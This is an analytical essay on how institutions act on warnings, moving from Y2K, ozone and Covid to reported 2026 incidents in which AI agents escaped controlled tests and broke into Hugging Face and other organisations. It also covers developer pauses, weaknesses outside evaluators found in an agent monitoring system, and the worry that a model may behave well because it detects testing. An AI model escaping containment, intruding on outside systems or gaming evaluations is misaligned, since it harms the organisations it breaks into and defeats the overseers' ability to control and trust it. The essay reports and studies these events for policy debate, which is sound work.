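Conflict or free-riding is the only condition that is fully present in all three failures and in none of the successes. Every company with a year 2000 fault had its own reason to fix it, because the company itself would have suffered. A bank that stopped making risky loans in 2006 would have lost business to its rivals. In July 2007 the head of Citigroup said that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance".

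Uncertainty doesn't explain nearly as well why people responded better to some warnings than to others. The geneticists at Asilomar acted on a danger that nobody had observed, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before they knew what had caused the ozone hole. Warning time doesn't explain the difference either. People have had decades to deal with climate change and had years to deal with the weaknesses in the banking system.

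The cases support slow-takeoff pessimists who worry about competition more than they support those who think people won't notice the danger, because a slower takeoff doesn't stop companies and countries from competing. They also suggest that making it costly to stay outside a treaty would help, since the Montreal Protocol reduced free-riding this way.

These cases are less useful to anyone who expects a fast takeoff, because none went from the first clear sign to irreversible disaster in a few days. Covid-19 and July 1914 came closest, and people handled the early weeks of both badly. The Covid-19 vaccines are the best precedent for a fast-takeoff optimist, because scientists designed them quickly by drawing on work done years before.

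### How a disaster opens the way for new policy

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon gives a more detailed account of when warnings change policy. He describes three largely independent streams: problems that people want the government to solve, policies that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as elections and public mood. A new policy becomes likely when somebody joins all three. Kingdon calls the short period when this is possible a policy window.

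A disaster can create an opportunity for policy change. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland (1997) studied what he calls focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, and they do harm, or reveal that greater harm is possible, to a particular place or group. The public learns of them at about the same time as officials do, so officials can't keep the problem quiet, and groups that have been demanding change get an audience. The US Congress had argued for some fourteen years over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

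Birkland found that a disaster is seldom enough to change policy without an organised group that has a policy ready. American earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, partly because scientists and engineers had organised to lobby for earthquake safety. The ozone hole fits this pattern well. It was sudden, anyone could understand the satellite pictures, and diplomats had already begun to negotiate.

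Kingdon gives several reasons why a window closes. People may feel they have dealt with the problem, even if they have only passed a weak law. They may fail to get action and stop trying. Another event may take over the news, or the officials who cared may leave. Sometimes nobody has a workable proposal while the window is open. WHO member states adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after Covid-19 appeared, and without the United States, which was leaving the organisation.

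Voters give politicians little reason to act before a disaster. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparation, even though the study estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Politicians who respond to this incentive will spend too little on preparation.

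Reforms made after a disaster can also focus on the wrong problem. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government reorganised its emergency planning around terrorism. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland argues that this weakened preparations for natural hazards, and in 2005 the government responded badly to Hurricane Katrina.

Gradual dangers fit the theory poorly, since they may never produce a sudden event. A Bucknell University professor who studies disasters made this point about Covid-19, calling it a "slow crisis" in contrast to the attacks of 2001. A slow AI takeoff might produce many sudden incidents or none. If one does occur, the outcome will, according to the theory, depend heavily on who has a proposal ready. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's advice that governments prepare in advance.

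### Why the historical record is weak evidence

Seven cases can't establish how often people act on warnings, especially when writers chose most of them to make a point. The record may also overstate failure. Suppose people see 100 dangers coming and prevent 90 of them. If historians write about all ten failures but only five of the successes, a reader will find twice as many failures as successes. The record can also understate failure, because a list of warnings leaves out dangers that nobody warned about.

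Even with a proper sample, researchers would have to agree on what happened in each case. In the discussion under *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, one reader counted climate change as a disaster that had happened despite warnings, but another doubted that the disaster had happened. The first replied that it was still going on and mentioned dying coral reefs.

When no disaster follows a warning, it can be hard to tell whether people averted the danger or the alarm was false. In 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new swine flu, and American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people within a few months. The virus never spread widely outside the army base, and the vaccine caused a rare form of paralysis in several hundred people. If the vaccinations had stopped the virus, the public would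 also have seen a frightening forecast followed by no epidemic. Investigators could tell the difference only because the virus had stopped spreading months before the vaccinations began.

Nobody survives an extinction to record it, and Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call the resulting gap in the historical record an "anthropic shadow". Sandberg has argued that people can still learn something from near misses. In an interview that Martin quotes, he discusses the many times the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war.

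Suppose history was equally likely to contain one near miss or ten, and each had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Half of the histories with one near miss would have survivors, but only about one in a thousand of those with ten would. Almost all survivors would then look back on a single near miss. If each near miss had only a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, nearly half of survivors would look back on ten. People do find many near misses at the height of the Cold War, which Sandberg calls "weirdly reassuring". This suggests that such crises were unlikely to end in extinction. But it doesn't show whether the reason was good judgment, safe equipment, or that even a full nuclear war would have left many survivors.

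Most of the successes also depended on a second chance. Governments wasted the early weeks of Covid-19 and still saved millions of lives later. They let the ozone layer deteriorate for more than a decade, and it can still recover. If a sufficiently powerful AI escapes human control, people may not get another attempt, so the share of disasters they eventually overcame is too optimistic a guide to how they would handle AI. A better guide is the share in which their first serious response was enough.

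The year 2000 bug is the most encouraging case by that standard, because nobody could postpone the deadline of 1 January 2000. But programmers knew the exact date and understood the fault, and they could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. AI developers don't know when a dangerous system will arrive, and they have no comparable way to test beforehand what it will do.

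## How AI developers and governments have acted on visible danger

Since July 2026, people arguing about how institutions respond to danger have been able to cite AI incidents as well as ozone holes and pandemics. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the agents had escaped from a controlled test and also broken into four other services. Within two months Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that their systems had broken into outside organisations during tests.

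In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepts that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and cost very little, but he thinks that more capable agents with the same disregard for limits could have caused a catastrophe. If he is right, the incident was a warning shot, and developers and governments have had several months to respond to it.

### Did developers stop?

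OpenAI halted part of its work twice, for about two weeks in the summer and for 11 days in the autumn.

The summer halt began on 20 July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI shut down a service it relied on for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a safer way to run code, and staff then decided case by case what else could resume.

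The two-week pause that made headlines covered only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and only for the newest models that OpenAI meant to release. Fortune noted that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it was still holding back some smaller experiments. It admitted to "great cost and delays" but gave no figures.

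OpenAI also delayed its next flagship model, Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. Early tests suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its models because of such concerns. By September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach that level, but that new safeguards made it safe enough to release, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers. In a test modelled on the July incident, an earlier model without its usual safeguards had tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI designed the test after the incident and produced the results itself, and a model might behave well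 because it can tell it is being tested.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September, when a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. It contained the incident, then set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before resuming training on 1 October.

The September incident makes the summer pause look less successful. In August OpenAI described new controls under which no single compromise should let a program reach the internet, though it had only begun to install some of its new protections. About a month later, a mistake in the settings let a model reach the internet. To its credit, the company noticed and paused again.

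On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company wanted to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. Mowshowitz's newsletter issue *AI #195* mentions that GPT-6.2 Astra was already out by 19 November, so OpenAI had replaced the shelved model within eight weeks. Whether the halt was restraint or a short delay depends on how much better the replacement behaves, which its release date cannot show.

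Anthropic began with more caution and then changed course more than once. In April it held back Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, from general release and gave it only to selected companies so they could prepare defences, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic insisted its own measures were solid enough for it to carry on. A month later Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

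On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining, the long initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted this, and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety work and building computing systems that make its models harder to steal. It will also wait 14 days before letting a newly trained model help with research on later ones. News reports differ on how far the pause extends. Scripps News, which carried a CNN report, wrote that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), from the Associated Press, mentions only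 the training delay.

Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company first sold shares to the public. Many things move a share price, so one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors judged the announcement, but a company that expects a pause to ruin it might take note.

### Did they keep their promises and report promptly?

Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, which was the strictest promise in the industry. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face incident could have tested it. Anthropic based its argument on what happens when one developer pauses and the others do not, which is the racing trap as a company inside it sees it.

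In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is weaker than the old one, which applied to a particular model that had become too capable for its safeguards. Now the company would have to lose faith in its whole business before the promise applied, and the company itself decides whether that has happened.

OpenAI has a similar commitment to slow or stop work that it can't make safe enough, and says it acted on this in July. Campaigners accuse it of breaking another commitment. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI, lets developers write their own safety standards and change them, as long as they do so openly and in good faith. Dispatches argues that OpenAI failed to meet even these requirements early in 2026, when it released a coding model even though its own testing had found one of the safeguards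 inadequate. OpenAI's report also said the model had a low tendency to misbehave. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thought the company was testing whether California would enforce the law, and her group asked the state's attorney general to investigate the alleged violation.

Developers also differed in how the public came to hear of their incidents.

| Developer | Disclosed in 2026 | What its AI had broken into | How it came out |
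|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face and other services | OpenAI announced it a day after shutting down its training service. Hugging Face had noticed an intrusion about a week earlier |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs |
| Meta | 5 August | One company | Meta blamed an error in a test that an outside firm had run |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies, in May | Google disclosed it after the *Wall Street Journal* asked |

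Google's case is the worst of the four. Its AI broke into three companies during a test of its hacking ability. Either Google knew about the break-ins in May and kept quiet for four months, or nobody there noticed them. Anthropic's search is more encouraging, because reading through 141,000 test runs shows that the company was looking for problems.

OpenAI kept finding unauthorised activity by its agents, and by late October it had told over 100 organisations about it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A hopeful reader will notice that OpenAI looked for the problem and told the people affected, while another will ask how so much had gone unnoticed before July.

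OpenAI was slower to tell the public that it had restarted training. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* dates the restart to 1 October, but OpenAI announced it on 23 October. For those three weeks, outsiders trying to judge whether the new protections were good enough did not know that OpenAI was already relying on them.

A duty to report works only if somebody can tell whose AI is responsible. In September the research group Transluce described attempts to break into a Canadian government website. The methods resembled those OpenAI's agents were using at around the same time, but Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. If the developer doesn't recognise its own system in such a case, nobody will report the incident.

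### Did governments compel anything?

OpenAI and Anthropic presented all these pauses as their own decisions. When OpenAI delayed Astra, a White House official said only that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration".

The United States briefly had a federal rule. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required companies training the largest AI models to tell the government they were doing so and to share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Because executive orders need no vote in Congress, a president can quickly issue one or cancel a predecessor's.

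Dispatches reports that in July 2025 Trump published an action plan and three executive orders to speed up the building and export of American AI. Congress would not pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, so in December he tried to get much the same result by executive order. By March 2026 he had accepted some rules on child safety and on the cost of electricity for data centres, both of which worried voters, but he still wanted to override state laws.

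In February 2026 the administration declared the AI developer Anthropic a threat to the security of its supply chain and barred it from government contracts, because the company would not let its AI be used for domestic surveillance or for weapons outside human control. Because the government could move this fast against Anthropic, it also has the capacity to act against developers that are too careless, if it wants to.

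Other governments had passed binding laws before the summer. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Since August 2026 it has allowed the European Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, require them to reduce serious risks, and fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. These laws are evidence that legislators can act on a danger before it has done much harm. But the American laws mostly require developers to publish and follow plans they write themselves.

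Washington responded to the incidents with agreements and committees. In late September Trump and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, though no law enforces the accord. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, so it has authority. The force began work in mid-October, starting a 120-day period that ends around mid-February 2027, and told developers to report incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

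The Justice Department formed its own task force in November. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* describes its job as protecting American AI from foreign actors and fraudsters. That is a real problem, but the summer's incidents revealed a different one, in which AI systems broke into companies without any criminal telling them to. The reforms after the 2001 attacks went wrong in much the same way.

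Trump has refused to slow AI development. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump's response to Amodei's September essay as "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Yet later that month the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The channel would help in a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

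Binding federal rules may still come. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, taking at least 56 of the 100 Senate seats and 250 of the 435 House seats by Wiblin's count in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development.

The president can still veto a bill. If every Democrat voted for an AI bill, four Republican senators would be enough to bring it to a vote. Overriding a veto would take eleven, plus about forty Republicans in the House. Wiblin thinks that would be very hard at today's level of concern, unless Congress weakened the bill until it did little. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as restoring controls on chip exports and requiring companies to protect their models from theft and perhaps to report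 incidents to Congress. Congress could also attach AI rules to bills it has to pass anyway.

### Was it enough?

Amodei had little reason to exaggerate how badly his own industry was doing, which makes his September essay useful evidence. In it, he gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI had begun to help build its successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is that he thought the Hugging Face incident could have happened at any company, including his. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage across the internet.

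He says he did not want to slow down in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thinks "an extra year or two" of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the risk.

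By that standard, the pauses so far are short. OpenAI's two halts lasted about 25 days in total, and neither covered all its training. Anthropic's pause lasted six weeks, about a ninth of one extra year. The delays also can't simply be added together, because if one company stops while another continues, the world's most advanced AI may arrive just as soon.

Amodei defended the six weeks as "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Six weeks would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. The delay is therefore long enough for the company to lose ground to competitors, but still far too short for the purpose he described in September.

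Faster research also reduces what a delay achieves. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought AI was much of the reason. Anthropic is not stopping work completely, but even a company that did so for six weeks would get about 77 percent further in a year than before if it worked at double speed the rest of the time.

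Limited outside checks have begun. Amodei proposed that every leading developer let independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had already tried a small version at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, with one researcher from each group.

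METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the safeguards it has in use, but the evaluators have not verified this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary from which the company could remove sensitive details. The review found faults that OpenAI had missed, but an inspector who needs the company's permission to publish is much less useful to a regulator.

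Auditors may also lack good enough methods for inspecting AI systems. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that the systems are changing faster than the methods auditors use on them. An auditor can check whether a company followed its procedures and still be unable to tell whether those procedures make its AI safe.

Some employees of AI companies petitioned for a slowdown in July, before their employers called for one, and Amodei links his plan to their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Their support for slowing down is evidence that people close to the technology consider the danger real, and it suggests that they did not expect their managers to deal with it unaided. Elon Musk, who backed Amodei's essay, doubted that research would slow at all and thought companies might instead withhold what they had developed from the public. Withholding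 it would do little to prevent incidents like the summer's, which happened during tests, before or apart from any release.

Critics disagree about what the essays are missing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Amodei's fear of a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow everyone down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts with little argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If alignment is harder than Amodei assumes, an extra year or two of careful work may not be enough.

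Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), moves some way towards Karpf's position. It proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and a power to block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities. But Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He had already doubted in June that politics could keep up. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

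### Two readings of the same record

The next table sorts the main responses by what prompted them and by whether anyone could enforce them.

| | Voluntary | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompted by foresight or test results** | Anthropic's limited release of Mythos and its six-week delay; OpenAI's delay of Astra and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The 2023 executive order, until 2025; the laws in California, New York and the EU |
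| **Prompted by an incident** | OpenAI's two pauses; outside evaluators; the White House accord | No federal law in the United States |

Someone who shares Schubert's view can find a good deal of support for it in these events. Amodei reacted to the Hugging Face incident much as Schubert had said people would react to the incidents in Hobbhahn's story, worrying less about the damage than about what similar agents could do within a year. OpenAI gave up weeks of training while its main rival carried on, which a developer in the earlier racing example would never do. Several of the responses also came before any incident had forced them.

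Amodei offers a reason to expect more of this. He says good recruits often join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that when he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, those companies become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff pushes developers towards safety, despite the opposite pressure from competing for customers. OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic's evaluators fits this account, though it also required OpenAI to give up far less than a long pause would have.

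Those who agree with Yudkowsky will point to the bottom right of the table. The incidents led to speeches, committees and an accord, but no rules that a reckless developer must obey. Anthropic dropped its most burdensome promise before it was needed. Trump and Amodei disagree about almost everything else here, yet both reject a halt because a rival might win. OpenAI had a second incident within about ten weeks of its first, although it had spent much of that time improving its security.

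But pessimists have to concede that Yudkowsky and Soares's "collective shrug" doesn't describe 2026, when developers stopped training runs, several chief executives asked for a slowdown and AI helped to decide an election. The weak point for optimists is that no developer has yet accepted a delay long enough to lose its place. The pauses show that companies will make some sacrifices for safety, but not what they will do when safety means giving up their lead, which is where the two views really disagree.

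### Barnett's forecast so far

In 2023 Barnett put a number on his optimism. He gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He listed some methods that would count:

- testing a model in a realistic simulation
- disturbing its internal settings and then questioning it
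- asking a second AI to judge whether it is lying
- examining its workings for hidden motives
- making many slightly different copies, in the hope that an honest one exposes the others

No American law requires anything like this yet. California's SB 53, the closest in subject, requires developers to report cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. But developers have to discover the deception first, and the law doesn't specify how to look for it. The executive order that Barnett cited as a sign of progress is no longer in force.

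Company practice has moved further than the law. OpenAI now runs detectors on the internal activity of its advanced models during training with tools, and passes anything suspicious to other AI systems for investigation. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they are supposed to stop the work. OpenAI's test based on the July incident was roughly the kind of simulation Barnett had in mind. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. A rival with no legal duty to do the same can spend that money on making its AI stronger, which is a reason to want a law even when the best developers behave well.

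Barnett's forecast could still come true, since it has eight years to run, nearly six of them after Trump's term ends in January 2029. The compulsory testing that Amodei proposes might well satisfy it, if the tests looked for deception. The public also favours rules by a wide margin, as Barnett expected. But he considered only whether a law would come by 2035, and Amodei thinks AI could do enormous damage within a year. A sensible law passed in 2034 would fulfil the forecast but could come seven years too late to prevent that damage.
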